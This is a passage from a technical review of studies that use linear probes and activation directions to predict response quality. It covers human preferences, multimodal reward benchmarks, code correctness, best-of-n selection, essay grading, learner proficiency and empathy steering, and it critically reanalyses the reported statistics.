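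We can't attribute the gap between these accuracies and Kirin's 61.5% to the judging prompt, because the models here are mostly larger, the pairs are different, and GPT-4 supplied many of the labels. Girrbach and colleagues also tried training probes on human votes from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, but found those labels too weak to be useful. That result is consistent with human preferences being harder to predict than a model's, though it doesn't test this directly.

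### Reading text that another model wrote

In Kirin's study, Ouro read replies written by other assistants. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, also used separate reader and writer models, in their case for best-of-*n* selection. They trained a linear probe *w* on Gemma 2 2B with the human preferences in HH-RLHF. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote eight responses to each of 1,000 new prompts. Gemma read each response with its prompt and produced a vector. For each prompt, they chose the response whose vector had the highest projection onto *w*.

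Only text passes from Qwen to Gemma, so the method needs no map between the two models' activations. The probe's accuracy could still depend on which model wrote the text, for example if a new chatbot has a style that the training data didn't cover.

The score doesn't measure Qwen's own activations, since the same words typed by a person would get the same score. Quality might be much easier or much harder to read from Qwen's activations than from Gemma's. Qwen's activations depend on its weights as well as the text so far, and Gemma has only the text. For example, Gemma's activations can't show whether Qwen gave most of the probability to the date it wrote or gave three other dates almost as much.

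Zhao and Jun were mainly interested in reducing the number of preference labels that a probe needs. If *z* is the difference between two responses' vectors, their method estimates *w*·*z* with a margin of error *D*, and asks people to label the pair with the largest value of

*D* − |*w*·*z*|.

Suppose one pair has an estimate of 0.9 with a margin of 0.6, and another has an estimate of 0.1 with a margin of 0.4. The first estimate is less precise, but its whole range lies above zero, so the preferred response is already clear. Subtracting each estimate from its margin gives −0.3 and 0.3, so the method selects the second pair for labeling. Choosing pairs this way led to better classification of held-out preferences than five other selection methods. The theory behind it assumes that preferences follow a linear score apart from random noise. Nonlinear networks did better in Kirin's study, which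 suggests that this assumption is only approximately true.

For best-of-eight selection, two trained reward models with 8 and 70 billion parameters judged the chosen responses. The new method again came out ahead of the other five, although some of the confidence intervals included zero. However, Zhao and Jun report each result as

100 × (new method − old method) / (old method − random choice),

where each term is an average judge score. If random choice scores 2.0, the old method 2.5 and the new one 2.6, the improvement is 20%. It is also 20% if the three scores are 2.00, 2.05 and 2.06. The results therefore don't show how much a response chosen by the probe improves on a random one. They also come from reward models rather than people, so any bias that the probe shares with those models would count in its favour.

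### Probes trained without preference labels

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, trained probes to judge responses about images without collecting any preferences. They damaged copies of human-written captions, for example by changing "two brown horses beside a red fence" to "two brown horses beside a blue fence". A linear probe then learned to score each original above its damaged copy. The reader models came from the Qwen3-VL family, which takes images as well as text. The probes used activations from a layer well below the top, averaged over the response.

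The table gives pairwise accuracy in percent on two benchmarks of human preferences. Li and colleagues used the second, Multimodal RewardBench, to choose the layer, so the first is the fairer test.

| Model size | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench, five categories | Multimodal RewardBench, safety and bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | 66.9 | 60.2 | 99.8 |
| 4B | 68.0 | 63.3 | 95.1 |
| 8B | 68.2 | 65.8 | 18.7 |
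| 32B | 72.4 | about 66 | 74.2 |

Accuracy rose slowly with model size, gaining 5.5 points on VL-RewardBench for a sixteenfold increase. The comparison is slightly uneven because the 2B and 8B probes were trained on four times as many pairs as the others. The 32B probe beat GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, which scored 65.8% on that benchmark.

Most of the pairs in VL-RewardBench test whether a response describes something that isn't in the image, which is close to what the probes were trained on. The 32B probe scored 81.0% on these pairs. The 181 pairs with general requests are the part of the benchmark closest to ordinary preference, and all four probes scored below chance on them. The 32B probe scored 47.5%, and the three smaller probes scored between 42.0% and 42.5%.

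Li and colleagues also compared probes with fully retrained reward models. With the 2B model and the same 15,000 AI-labelled preference pairs, a probe scored 57.7% on Multimodal RewardBench and full retraining scored 68.6%. A probe trained on the same number of damaged captions reached 68.2%, although on the five categories in the table it scored 58.4% and full retraining scored 61.3%. On the parts of VL-RewardBench that didn't overlap with the preference data, a probe trained on captions with a single changed word scored 74.7% and full retraining scored 72.7%. A probe can therefore perform about as well as a fully retrained reward model when its training pairs resemble the test, but it does much worse when both are trained on the same preference labels.

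Prompting the model for a written judgement can also work better than using a probe. On MMRB2, a newer benchmark, the 32B model scored 64.6% with written judgements and 59.9% with the probe. The probe takes far less compute because it needs only one pass over each response, while the written method generates two judgements for each pair, one for each order of the responses.

### Length, authorship and predictability

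Li and colleagues attribute the 8B probes' very poor result in the table's safety and bias column to response length. Shorter responses tend to be the right ones in that category, so a probe does very well if it gives them higher scores and very badly if it gives longer responses higher scores. Across repeated training runs, the probes' scores had a correlation with response length of −0.57 at 2B and +0.44 at 8B.

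This happened even though most of the damaged captions were exactly as long as the originals. Each training step also compared originals with damaged captions of other images, and those captions varied in length, so the probe could still learn a preference about length. The 2B probe scored higher than the 8B probe on Multimodal RewardBench overall (70.8% versus 65.9%), although the 8B probe scored higher in every category except safety and bias.

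Authorship can mislead a probe even more. In one experiment, Li and colleagues paired each human caption with a caption that the 2B model had written for the same image, and trained a probe to prefer the human one. The probe scored 36.0% on Multimodal RewardBench, below the 50% expected by chance. It had learned to tell human writing from model writing, but the benchmark contains only responses written by models. When the probe chose among 16 captions for an image, 42% of its choices mentioned an object that wasn't in the image, compared with 39% for random choices. In their main method, Li and colleagues avoided this problem by pairing captions from the same person.

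Girrbach and colleagues' study of judging prompts used a milder version of the same shortcut, training some probes with responses from strong models as good examples and responses from weak models as bad ones. When comparing pairs of responses, these probes scored within a point of probes trained on preferences. They did worse than those probes at ranking responses from 22 models to the same request, with GPT-5 mini's ranking as the standard. For Phi-4, the rank correlation was 0.43 with preference labels, 0.33 with strong-versus-weak labels, and 0.38 for written ratings on the ten-point scale. Qwen3 showed the same pattern. Some of the gap may be because the strong-versus-weak probes relied on the style of particular models. The preference labels also came from the same collection as the test prompts, which may have helped the probes trained on them.

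A probe might also measure predictability, meaning the probability the reader model assigns to the text. This is plausible because a model uses its activations to predict the next token. Judging responses by their probability alone, with no training, scored between 52.5% and 56.9% on VL-RewardBench with the 2B, 4B and 8B models, so predictability is weakly related to preference.

Li and colleagues separated predictability from truth by comparing captions with edited versions, some false and some still true. When the edit introduced an error, both the probes and the probability score ranked the original higher at least 93% of the time. When the edit kept the caption true, the probability score still ranked the original higher 91% of the time, so it mostly reflected the edit itself. The 2B probe did so in 51.2% of these cases, close to the 50% expected from a measure of truth. The 8B probe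 did so in only 29.1%, so it had some other bias. Kirin's baselines on HH-RLHF covered length but not predictability, so predictability could account for some of the 61.5%.

### Splitting preference into six dimensions

A preference may combine several qualities. *Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces MRMBench, a benchmark for testing which of them a model encodes. It has separate labels for how harmless, helpful, correct, coherent, complex and verbose a response is. For each dimension, a linear classifier predicts the label from the last layer's output at the end of the response. Huo and colleagues tested trained reward models, with ordinary models as baselines. The table shows accuracy in percent for four of these models on the easier version of the benchmark, which has two labels per dimension.

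| Model | Harmless | Helpful | Correct | Coherent | Complex | Verbose | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B (reward model) | 90.9 | 71.1 | 72.6 | 69.9 | 91.1 | 82.2 | 79.6 |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct (baseline) | 80.4 | 66.3 | 69.4 | 67.0 | 89.1 | 79.1 | 75.2 |
| RM-Gemma-2B (reward model) | 54.5 | 71.7 | 74.5 | 72.5 | 90.9 | 82.2 | 74.4 |
| Gemma-2-2B (baseline) | 68.7 | 60.1 | 58.8 | 64.9 | 88.4 | 74.2 | 69.2 |

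Huo and colleagues conclude that reward models capture human preferences effectively but struggle to capture several dimensions at once. The reward models have higher averages than the baselines here, but this may not show that the probes detected preferences. UltraRM-13B, in the third row, is more than six times the size of RM-Gemma-2B and from a different family, yet it has the same six accuracies to within 0.1 points, in a different order. This would be very unlikely if the probes had detected any signal. A better explanation is that the probes for both models gave every response the more common label, so each accuracy is just that label's share of the test data.

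If so, a probe that ignores the activations would average 74.4% and beat the Gemma baseline by 5 points. Once UltraRM's figures are reordered to match the others, none of the sixteen models would beat such guessing by more than 0.2 points on any dimension except harmlessness. On harmlessness, the best reward model would beat it by 36 points, and LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct would beat it by 26.

Huo and colleagues report that about 58% of the source data has the more common helpfulness label. This explanation would require the test data to be more lopsided than that, which counts against it. However, they trained each classifier for only one pass through its examples and at a low learning rate, which may have been too little for it to learn much. MRMBench is therefore good evidence that models encode harmlessness in a readable form, but weak evidence about the other five dimensions.

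### Choosing the best of sixteen

Huo and colleagues also report that a reward model's score on MRMBench correlates strongly with how well language models perform after training against that reward model. Li and colleagues found no such link between a probe's benchmark accuracy and its usefulness for best-of-*n* selection. They had the 2B and 8B models write 16 captions for each image, used a probe to choose one, and measured the share of chosen captions that mentioned an object not in the image, averaged over two sets of images and both models.

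| Method of choosing | Captions with an absent object |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 39.1% |
| Single caption, most probable token at each step | 37.1% |
| 8B probe trained on damaged captions | 39.7% |
| Probe trained on the models' own outputs | 32.1% |
| Best available caption | 7.7% |

The 8B probe scored 68.2% on VL-RewardBench but did no better than random choice at choosing captions. It could reliably tell a caption from a copy with one error, but the error changed the score at most about as much as scores typically varied within a set of 16 captions. Differences in wording and content between the captions could therefore easily outweigh an error.

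The probe that did help was trained on different data, 3,462 pairs of the models' own outputs. Automatic checks sorted each pair into a better and a worse response to the same prompt, which matched the choice the probe would later make. The probe lowered the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image by 5.1 percentage points relative to the single caption (95% interval 3.1 to 7.1). When training left out one of the two image sets, the share on that set fell by 4.1 points.

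This probe was worse at judging other models' responses on VL-RewardBench, with 61.5% accuracy compared with 67.9% for a 2B probe trained on damaged captions. About 70% of this probe's training pairs contrasted right and wrong answers to questions, and few resembled the invented details that dominate the benchmark. On the reasoning part of MMRB2, it scored 53.9%, about level with the other probe's 53.3%.

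Probes with similar accuracy on one benchmark can also differ on another. Li and colleagues trained two 2B probes on different subsets of the damaged captions, split by whether a separate image-matching model could detect the damage. The probes scored 59.7% and 60.3% in the five categories of Multimodal RewardBench, but 72.0% and 78.4% on the invented details in VL-RewardBench.

The gain in caption quality should be treated with caution, because the same measure of absent objects was used to label the training captions and to score the final choices. A caption could also score well by saying less. Even on this measure, the probe achieved only about a sixth of the improvement possible from always choosing the best of the 16 captions.

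## Do probes do better when quality has a fixed standard?

Probes for human preference learn from labels that people often disagree about. Correctness labels for code are more consistent, since anyone who runs a program's tests should get the same result. Di Cicco's probe predicts from the prompt alone whether a small Qwen model's code will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881.

### Removing the effect of length

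Prompt length on its own gives an AUROC of 0.657, so the probe's result may partly reflect length. Di Cicco removed its effect as follows:

1. Split the tasks at random into a training set (80%) and a test set (20%).
2. For each of the activation's 2,560 entries, fit a straight line to the training tasks that predicts the entry from the number of tokens in the prompt.
3. Subtract the line's prediction from the entry, in training and test tasks alike.
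4. Train a new probe on the remainders and score it on the test tasks.

Suppose the line for one entry is 2 + 0.01 × tokens. It predicts 5 for a 300-token prompt, so if the actual value is 5.4, subtracting the prediction leaves 0.4. A 500-token prompt with a value of 7.4 also leaves 0.4, so this entry no longer distinguishes the two prompts. After the subtraction, no entry is linearly correlated with length in the training data, and neither is any weighted sum of entries, including the projection onto any direction.

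The AUROC fell only to 0.842. The procedure misses curved relationships, so an entry that is highest for medium-length prompts would still carry information about length. But Di Cicco also fitted three kinds of nonlinear model to length alone, and none scored above 0.657, so the remaining length information can't explain much of the 0.842.

The subtraction can also remove some of what the activations encode about difficulty, if harder tasks tend to have longer descriptions. The drop of 0.039 is therefore not an exact measure of how much the original probe relied on length.

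The probe is probably predicting task difficulty to a large extent. The tasks ranged from easy to hard, and the model solved 40.1% of them on the first attempt. Di Cicco also limited each attempt to 1,024 tokens, so some programs may have failed because they were cut short. A probe that could recognise tasks needing long programs would predict those failures too.

### Predicting before the model writes

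This probe uses only the prompt, so it can't be used to choose between programs for the same task. It could help a developer decide where to use more computation, for example by sending unpromising tasks to a stronger model. In Di Cicco's experiment, the same model fixed only 20 of its 266 failed programs when given the failed code and the error message and allowed up to four repairs. He also wanted to test whether a successful repair shifts the activations in a characteristic direction, but only 14 programs passed after the first repair, too few to estimate one.

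### Choosing among finished solutions

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling*, probed finished solutions instead. Their first, simple test used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems. They averaged Llama-3.1-8B's activations over all the tokens of each solution and compressed each average to 50 numbers, keeping the directions along which solutions varied most. A Fisher discriminant then classified held-out solutions as right or wrong with about 80% accuracy, whichever layer the activations came from.

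Llama solves about 47% of MATH problems at the first attempt, so labelling every solution wrong would be correct about 53% of the time. The test also pooled solutions to different problems, so some of the improvement over 53% may come from detecting hard problems.

Best-of-*n* selection removes that advantage, because all the candidates answer the same problem. For this purpose, Guo and colleagues built a scorer called SWIFT. For each token *t*, it joins the activations from all layers into one long list and takes two projections of that list. One gives the token's reward *r*ₜ. The other, squashed to lie between 0 and 1, gives the token's weight *g*ₜ. The solution's score is the weighted average

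*R* = Σ *g*ₜ*r*ₜ / Σ *g*ₜ.

For example, if three tokens have rewards of 1, 2 and −3 and weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the score is −2.1, whereas the plain average is 0. With equal weights, SWIFT would be an ordinary linear probe on the average activation. Unequal weights let it give more weight to the tokens that matter most. In the examples that Guo and colleagues examined, numbers, mathematical symbols and words such as "answer" often had the most influence on the score.

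Guo and colleagues trained SWIFT on eight solutions to each of 6,000 problems, with each solution labelled by whether its final answer was right, and tested it on 500 other problems. The same model wrote and read the solutions. The table gives the percentage of MATH problems solved when SWIFT chose the solution and when Skywork chose it. Skywork, which has 8 billion parameters, had the highest average on MATH of the six published reward models that Guo and colleagues tested.

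| Writer model | One solution | Skywork, best of 4 / 16 / 64 | SWIFT, best of 4 / 16 / 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 43.8 / 48.4 / 48.8 | 49.8 / 54.6 / 53.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.2 | 52.2 / 52.4 / 53.4 | 55.4 / 59.4 / 62.6 |
| Ministral-8B | 51.0 | 56.8 / 59.0 / 61.6 | 57.8 / 61.6 / 62.8 |

SWIFT had the advantage of being trained on solutions by the same model whose solutions it later scored. Guo and colleagues therefore retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model, Eurus, on the solutions used in their experiments. Averaged over the three models that wrote solutions and three values of *n*, SWIFT still led by 6.4 percentage points on MATH, 4.9 on AQuA-RAT (algebra word problems) and 0.6 on GSM8K (school arithmetic). It led by 8.0 points on questions about code and 3.0 on a test of common sense. With 500 problems, each percentage has a standard error of around 2 points,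 so the GSM8K result is effectively a tie.

The main comparison leaves out majority voting, which picks the most common final answer among the candidates and needs no training. Majority voting is an obvious alternative when answers have a fixed form, so the advantage over reward models doesn't establish that SWIFT is the best low-compute method.

SWIFT has about 270,000 parameters for Llama-3.1-8B, compared with roughly 7 to 13 billion for the reward models, and scoring a solution takes orders of magnitude less computation. Using only four layers cut its size by nearly 90% and lowered its average over the three mathematics datasets from 74.6% to 74.5%. The developer still has to generate all *n* solutions, collect 48,000 labelled solutions for each dataset and train a new scorer for every writer model. Someone without access to activations can instead train SWIFT on the model's logits, which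 are its raw scores for each possible next token. This version averaged 52.8% on MATH, about the same as Skywork and 4.7 points below the full version.

### Agreement with essay grades

Essay grading has a looser standard than an answer key because graders have to interpret a rubric that describes what each grade requires. Huang, Wang and Hsieh (2026), in *Inside the Scorer*, tested whether activations predict such grades on BESTEP, an English test for university students in Taiwan. They put 75 responses into a grading prompt and ran them through 25 models that had no chat training. Each probe was a ridge regression (a linear regression with a penalty on large weights) fitted to activations at the token where the model would write its score. It predicted one response's grade after training on the other responses to the same type of task.

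The researchers measured success by *R*², the share of the variation in grades that the predictions explain. At each model's best layer, *R*² averaged 0.43 for short answers, 0.63 for emails and 0.77 for essays. The essays averaged about 214 words and the short answers about 47, so the essays gave the probes more evidence. The short answers also had a coarser grading scale and the fewest examples, 21. Any of these three differences could explain their lower *R*².

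Huang and colleagues compared these results with probes trained on shuffled grades. After correcting for the number of layers tried, the real probes did significantly better in all 25 models on essays, but in only 9 on short answers. The probes could still have relied on length, since longer essays may get better grades.

The probes matched human grades better than the models' own scores did. The score a model was about to give had a median correlation of only 0.41 with the human grade. In the previous section's comparison of judging prompts, written ratings matched grades better than probes did, but those ratings came from models trained to follow instructions. Huang and colleagues' probes typically explained about a third less of the variation at the last layer than at the best layer, so a model's output can leave out information that its middle layers contain.

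### A new essay question

Most studies of essay grading use a measure called quadratic weighted kappa. It compares the average squared difference between human and predicted grades, *D*, with the average *D*₀ after pairing every human grade with every predicted grade:

*κ* = 1 − *D* / *D*₀.

Suppose four essays have human grades of 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a probe predicts 2, 2, 3 and 3. Then *D* is 0.5, *D*₀ is 1.5 and kappa is 0.67. If the probe predicted 3 every time, *D* and *D*₀ would both be 1.5 and kappa would be 0, even though three of the four predictions would be within one grade of the human grade. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. Because the differences are squared, an error of two grades counts four times as much as an error of one.

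*Activations as Features* (Chi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested probes on a public collection of American students' essays on eight questions. The probes were trained on essays about seven of the questions and tested on essays about the eighth, with each question held out in turn. They predicted overall grades and grades for traits such as content and word choice. Each probe took its input from a single attention head, one of the parallel components of an attention block. With Qwen3-8B, kappa averaged 0.654 across the eight questions, ranging from 0.521 to 0.718. A recent system built specifically for grading essays on new questions averaged 0.597.

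This comparison favours the probes because Chi and colleagues picked the best head for each test by its score on the test essays, and Llama-2-7b, for example, has 1,024 heads to choose from. They acknowledge that their results therefore don't show an improvement over existing systems. The experiment does show that some heads carry information about grades that applies to a new question, but a teacher who set a new question wouldn't know which heads to use.

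Kappa depended heavily on the text around the essay. The full input contained the essay question, the essay and an instruction to evaluate a particular trait. With Llama-2-7b, kappa fell from 0.652 to 0.576 without the question, 0.541 without the instruction, and 0.527 without either. This is more direct evidence that judging prompts help than the preference studies gave, because the model and the essays stayed the same.

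Zuo, You and colleagues (2026), in *From Texts to Scores*, studied eight models using two collections of English essays and one of Portuguese essays. Their conclusion was somewhat different: information about essay quality was robust to the choice of prompting strategy. The two findings are compatible if including an instruction matters much more than how it is worded. Zuo and colleagues also report that probes partly transfer to new essay questions, even when the rubrics differ.

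Nonlinear probes did about as well as linear ones in Zuo and colleagues' study and worse in Chi and colleagues'. In the latter, a small nonlinear network averaged 0.554 on new questions with Qwen3-8B, 0.1 below the linear probe. Chi and colleagues take this as a sign that models encode essay traits linearly. But a nonlinear network can also approximate a linear function, so its lower score may only mean that it overfitted the seven training questions.

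### Is there a single direction for essay quality?

Chi and colleagues also computed a direction for each combination of question and trait. They took the average activation of the essays at each grade, subtracted the average for each lower grade from the average for each higher one, and added up all the differences. With four grades, this gives

3*μ*₄ + *μ*₃ − *μ*₂ − 3*μ*₁,

where *μ*₄ is the average for the top grade and *μ*₁ the average for the bottom one. The top and bottom grades have the most influence, however few essays received them, so the direction can be noisy.

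Chi and colleagues compared directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. On five of the eight questions, the directions for different traits had an average similarity above 0.8 in most or all of the models tested. On the other three, the average ranged from about 0.6 to over 0.85, depending on the model. When they compared the same trait across questions, similarity stayed above 0.7 for language and narrative quality but was lower or more variable for traits such as content. This makes sense because good content depends on the question more than good language does. They contradict themselves on whether directions usually differ more between traits or between questions, so the figures don't settle that.

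Traits can show high similarity even when a model distinguishes them. Essays with good grammar also tend to have good vocabulary and organisation, so the average difference between essays with high and low grammar grades includes differences in the other two traits. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by changing one trait at a time. They had a large Llama model rewrite 26 good responses, making only the grammar worse in one version, only the vocabulary in another, and so on. Two trained graders, working separately, identified the intended trait in all 104 rewrites.

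After a correction for noise, the similarity was 0.49 between the directions for grammar and vocabulary, and −0.10 between those for grammar and relevance of argument. A trait's direction in the essays was more similar to its direction in other tasks than to the directions for other traits in the essays. In short answers, however, grammar and spelling had the same direction. This may be partly due to the rewrites, since a spelling mistake can look like a grammatical one.

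These results suggest that a direction fitted to overall grades mixes several properties. It may work well as long as those properties improve together, but it will be less reliable if, for example, a new group of students writes fluently but argues poorly.

### A new group of learners

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan (2026), in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora*, tested whether probes transfer to different groups of learners. They collected 6,049 texts by people learning Arabic, Czech, English, Estonian, German, Italian or Portuguese. The texts came from nine collections, or corpora, all labelled on the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), which runs from A1 (beginner) to C2 (most advanced). They probed seven embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers that summarises its meaning. As a baseline, they fitted a nonlinear model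 to text length, average sentence length and average word length.

In the first test, the training and test texts came from the same nine corpora. In the second, the researchers trained the probes on eight corpora and tested them on the ninth. The table shows quadratic weighted kappa, averaged over all models, layers and probe types.

| Method | Same corpora | New corpus |
|---|---|---|
| Probes | 0.587 | 0.379 |
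| Three surface measures | 0.446 | 0.336 |

The probes' advantage over the surface measures shrank from 0.141 to 0.043. Neither larger models nor nonlinear probes fixed this. The highest kappa on new corpora, 0.520, came from a linear regression on a model with 0.6 billion parameters, but only at its best layer.

Lyngbaek and Kristensen-McLachlan conclude that the probes had learned features of particular corpora, such as their language, topics and rating methods, instead of a general measure of proficiency. A probe could get close to the right level by recognising the corpus, because the corpora differ in their mix of levels. In the Italian corpus, 96% of texts are at A2 or B1, while one of the English corpora has only one text below B1. Always guessing the level nearest to each corpus's average would give a kappa of about 0.23 across all the texts combined. Guessing a single level for every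 text in a new corpus gives a kappa of 0.

Topic can be a similar shortcut, because language exams often set different tasks at different levels. A probe could learn that a self-introduction is probably by a beginner. The CEFR labels also came from different sources. One corpus used the level of the learner's course, another used the average of three raters, and a third converted rankings from 37 online judges. The same label could therefore refer to somewhat different levels of ability.

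The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. For five of the seven languages, leaving out the corpus also meant leaving out the language, so the test was much harder than Chi and colleagues' test, which used a new question but similar students. On new corpora, the probes' predictions were spread more evenly over the levels. This is consistent with the probes losing a useful shortcut, but it doesn't show which one.

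Part of the drop may also occur because kappa divides by *D*₀, which is small when a corpus covers few levels. If a probe's predictions were distributed like the true levels, the same average squared error of 0.5 would give a kappa of about 0.79 on all nine corpora together but 0.23 on the Italian corpus alone. The shrinking advantage over surface measures is more convincing evidence of failure than the fall to 0.379, because it compares both methods on the same test.

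### Accuracy and transfer

None of these studies trained one probe for correctness and another for preference on the same responses, which would be the clearest test of whether a fixed standard helps. The available figures are hard to compare. Di Cicco's AUROC of 0.881 and the 61.5% accuracy of Kirin's preference probe both give the probability of ranking a pair correctly. But each of Di Cicco's pairs consists of two different tasks, which may differ greatly in difficulty, while each of Kirin's consists of two replies in the same conversation.

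SWIFT gives better evidence that a fixed standard raises accuracy, because it chooses between solutions to the same problem and still beats reward models with thousands of times as many parameters. Clean labels probably help, since a probe trained on them doesn't have to average out disagreements between people. SWIFT had other advantages over Kirin's probe, including activations from the model that wrote the text and a weight for each token.

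A fixed standard does not seem to be enough for a probe to transfer to new data. All nine learner corpora used the CEFR scale, yet the probes did little better than three surface measures when tested on a new corpus. Chi and colleagues' probes transferred better across essay questions, where the students and the language stayed similar. For correctness, Di Cicco used a single benchmark, and Guo and colleagues' main results come from probes trained and tested on the same dataset. These results don't show whether a probe trained on algebra would identify a correct proof or program.

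When a probe transfers poorly to new tasks, replacing it is cheaper if quality has a fixed standard. A developer with new programming tasks can run tests to label thousands of solutions automatically, then fit a new probe. To do the same for essays, she would need to pay graders.

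## Does a direction for tone predict how responses are rated?

The probes in the previous two sections were trained on preferences, grades or test results. A direction for tone needs no such labels, because a researcher can have a model write warm and cold texts and subtract their average activations. This makes it much easier to obtain than a preference probe, but it can predict which responses people judge best only if the projection tracks how warm a response seems to readers and readers think better of warmer responses.

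### Separating empathetic text from other text

*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) treats empathy as a willingness to set aside an assigned task to help someone in need. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4 Turbo wrote 50 pairs of texts about five scenarios, with instructions to put human wellbeing first in one text of each pair and efficiency first in the other. In one scenario, a character whose task is to collect coins sees someone being harassed.

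Cadile ran the texts through three models, averaged the activations over each text, and took the mean difference on 35 pairs. On the other 15 pairs, the best layer had an AUROC of 1.00 in Phi-3-mini (a 3.8-billion-parameter Microsoft model), 1.00 in Qwen2.5-7B, and 0.996 in Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained to remove its safety guardrails. With 15 texts of each kind, there are 225 comparisons, so 0.996 means one was wrong.

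These figures probably depend more on the texts than on the probes. Cadile also tried 100 random directions in Phi-3. Their AUROCs averaged 0.50 with a standard deviation of 0.24, and one in twenty exceeded 0.857. If the two sets of texts had not differed, the standard deviation would have been about 0.11. The sets must therefore differ in so many ways that even a random direction often separates them, with either set scoring higher. Removing 41 words such as "compassion" left Phi-3's AUROC at 1.00, so the probe doesn't depend on those keywords, but it could still depend on other differences in content, such as how much of a text is about objectives.

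Jisun (2026), in *Detection ≠ Reliable Control*, used subtler material: replies to people seeking mental health support on Reddit. Annotators had already graded these replies under EPITOME, a scheme that divides empathy into parts. Jisun built a "recognition" direction for showing an understanding of what the other person is going through, and a "resonance" direction for responding with warmth or concern. Each direction was the mean difference between 100 replies with the highest grade and 100 with the lowest, in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9b and Qwen2.5-7B.

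A direction like this may reflect only wording that a much simpler system could detect. To check, Jisun used a classifier to score how empathetic each text looked on the surface, based on its sentence embedding. Jisun then subtracted the part of each projection that this score predicted, much as Di Cicco did with prompt length.

On held-out replies, the average projections for high and low grades were 1.3 to 2.3 standard deviations apart before this subtraction and 0.67 to 1.10 apart after it. If the projections are normally distributed with equal spread, these gaps correspond to an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.95 before and 0.68 to 0.78 after. The directions therefore carry information that the surface score doesn't, though some of it may still be about wording, which a single number can't fully capture. Even before the subtraction, the directions separated graded replies less cleanly than Cadile's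 directions separated texts written to contrast with each other.

### Twelve scored responses

Cadile also tested whether the projection tracks degrees of empathy. Phi-3 generated 12 responses, and human scorers rated each one 0, 1 or 2 for empathy. The correlation between these scores and the projections in Phi-3 was 0.71. With only 12 responses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.23 to 0.91, so the true relationship could be weak or very strong. Cadile reports the correlation for layer 8, although layer 12 had separated the held-out pairs best. If the choice of layer depended on these 12 responses, the 0.71 correlation is too high.

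Cadile then ran the same responses through Qwen and Dolphin, using each model's own empathy direction. The correlations fell to −0.06 for Qwen and 0.18 for Dolphin, and their probes classified only 5 and 7 of the 12 responses correctly. Cadile attributes this to models representing empathy in different coordinates, so that a direction from one is meaningless in another. But each direction was fitted to the activations of the model it was used on, so a difference in coordinates can't make the probes disagree about a text. It would matter if Cadile had applied Phi-3's direction to Qwen's activations.

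More likely, directions fitted to texts by Claude and GPT-4 did not carry over well to Phi-3's writing. Phi-3 may have had an advantage because it was reading its own responses. The sample is also too small to say much about the differences between models. Dolphin's 95% interval, about −0.44 to 0.68, overlaps much of Phi-3's. Still, although all three probes had a near-perfect AUROC on the held-out pairs, two of them did not give clearly useful scores on new text.

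All of Phi-3's projections were negative, between −24 and −10, and the more empathetic responses were generally closer to zero. Cadile interprets this to mean that the direction measures "absence of task focus" more than the presence of empathy. The negative values are weak evidence for this, because adding a constant to every projection could make them all positive without changing the ranking.

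The way Cadile built the direction is a better reason to believe this interpretation. The unempathetic texts were written under an instruction to concentrate on the task, so the mean difference runs from task focus to empathy, and a response can score higher by being either more empathetic or less focused. An aimless response could therefore score as well as a kind one. If the user only wants the task done, the direction might even rank the worse response higher.

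### Checking the instruments

Jisun also wanted to know whether adding the directions makes replies more empathetic. If measured empathy does not change, the steering may have had no effect, or the instrument may be too coarse to detect an effect. Jisun therefore tested the instruments before interpreting any lack of change.

GPT-4o and a Moonshot AI model rated replies from 1 to 7 for each kind of empathy. A classifier trained on the graded Reddit replies gave each reply an expected grade between 0 and 2. The basic test of each instrument was whether it could distinguish the models' ordinary replies to emotional prompts from their replies to neutral ones.

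For resonance, all three instruments could do this easily, with gaps of at least 2.6 standard deviations in every model. For recognition, the results depended on the instrument. GPT-4o's scores showed a large difference in all three models, while the Moonshot judge's scores showed a clear one only in Gemma. The classifier's scores showed a moderate difference in Llama and Gemma and none in Qwen.

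A finer test used 16 pairs of replies that differed only in the middle, where one described the person's particular experience and the other gave a generic acknowledgement. The classifier gave the specific reply a higher recognition score in 11 of the 16 pairs, which is not reliably better than chance. This is partly because the classifier had effectively learned only two of the three grades. It never predicted the middle grade in a held-out test of 617 replies.

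Human readers did no better. Six volunteers compared eight pairs of replies that Jisun had written to differ in warmth. They chose the warmer reply in 23 of 42 decisions, not counting six answers of "same". On eight pairs written to differ in understanding, they chose the reply meant to show more understanding in 21 of 47 decisions.

The volunteers also compared eight pairs of Qwen's replies, one written with steering towards resonance and one without. They chose the steered reply 13 times and the unsteered one 16 times, and saw no difference 19 times. Jisun doesn't count this as evidence that steering has no effect on readers, because the panel had failed on pairs designed to differ. The problem may be these particular pairs or the use of six untrained raters. But if readers in general can't agree on which of two replies is warmer, no direction can predict their individual judgments well.

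### Steering towards empathy

Jisun generated replies to 50 prompts while adding each direction at strengths of up to eight standard deviations of its projection. Adding the resonance direction raised the classifier's resonance score in all three models, but by very different amounts. The table compares each gain with the "natural gap", the difference between the average scores of ordinary replies to emotional and to neutral prompts.

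| Model | Gain from steering | Natural gap | Gain as share of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.29 | 1.10 | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 1.39 | 8% |
| Gemma-2-9b | 0.05 | 1.29 | 4% |

Forty of the 50 prompts were emotional, so the average score started roughly four-fifths of the way from the neutral score to the emotional one. The percentages therefore don't measure progress from a neutral tone to an emotional one. Neutral prompts contributed almost nothing to the gains. In Qwen, steering mainly produced somewhat higher scores for replies that already scored well.

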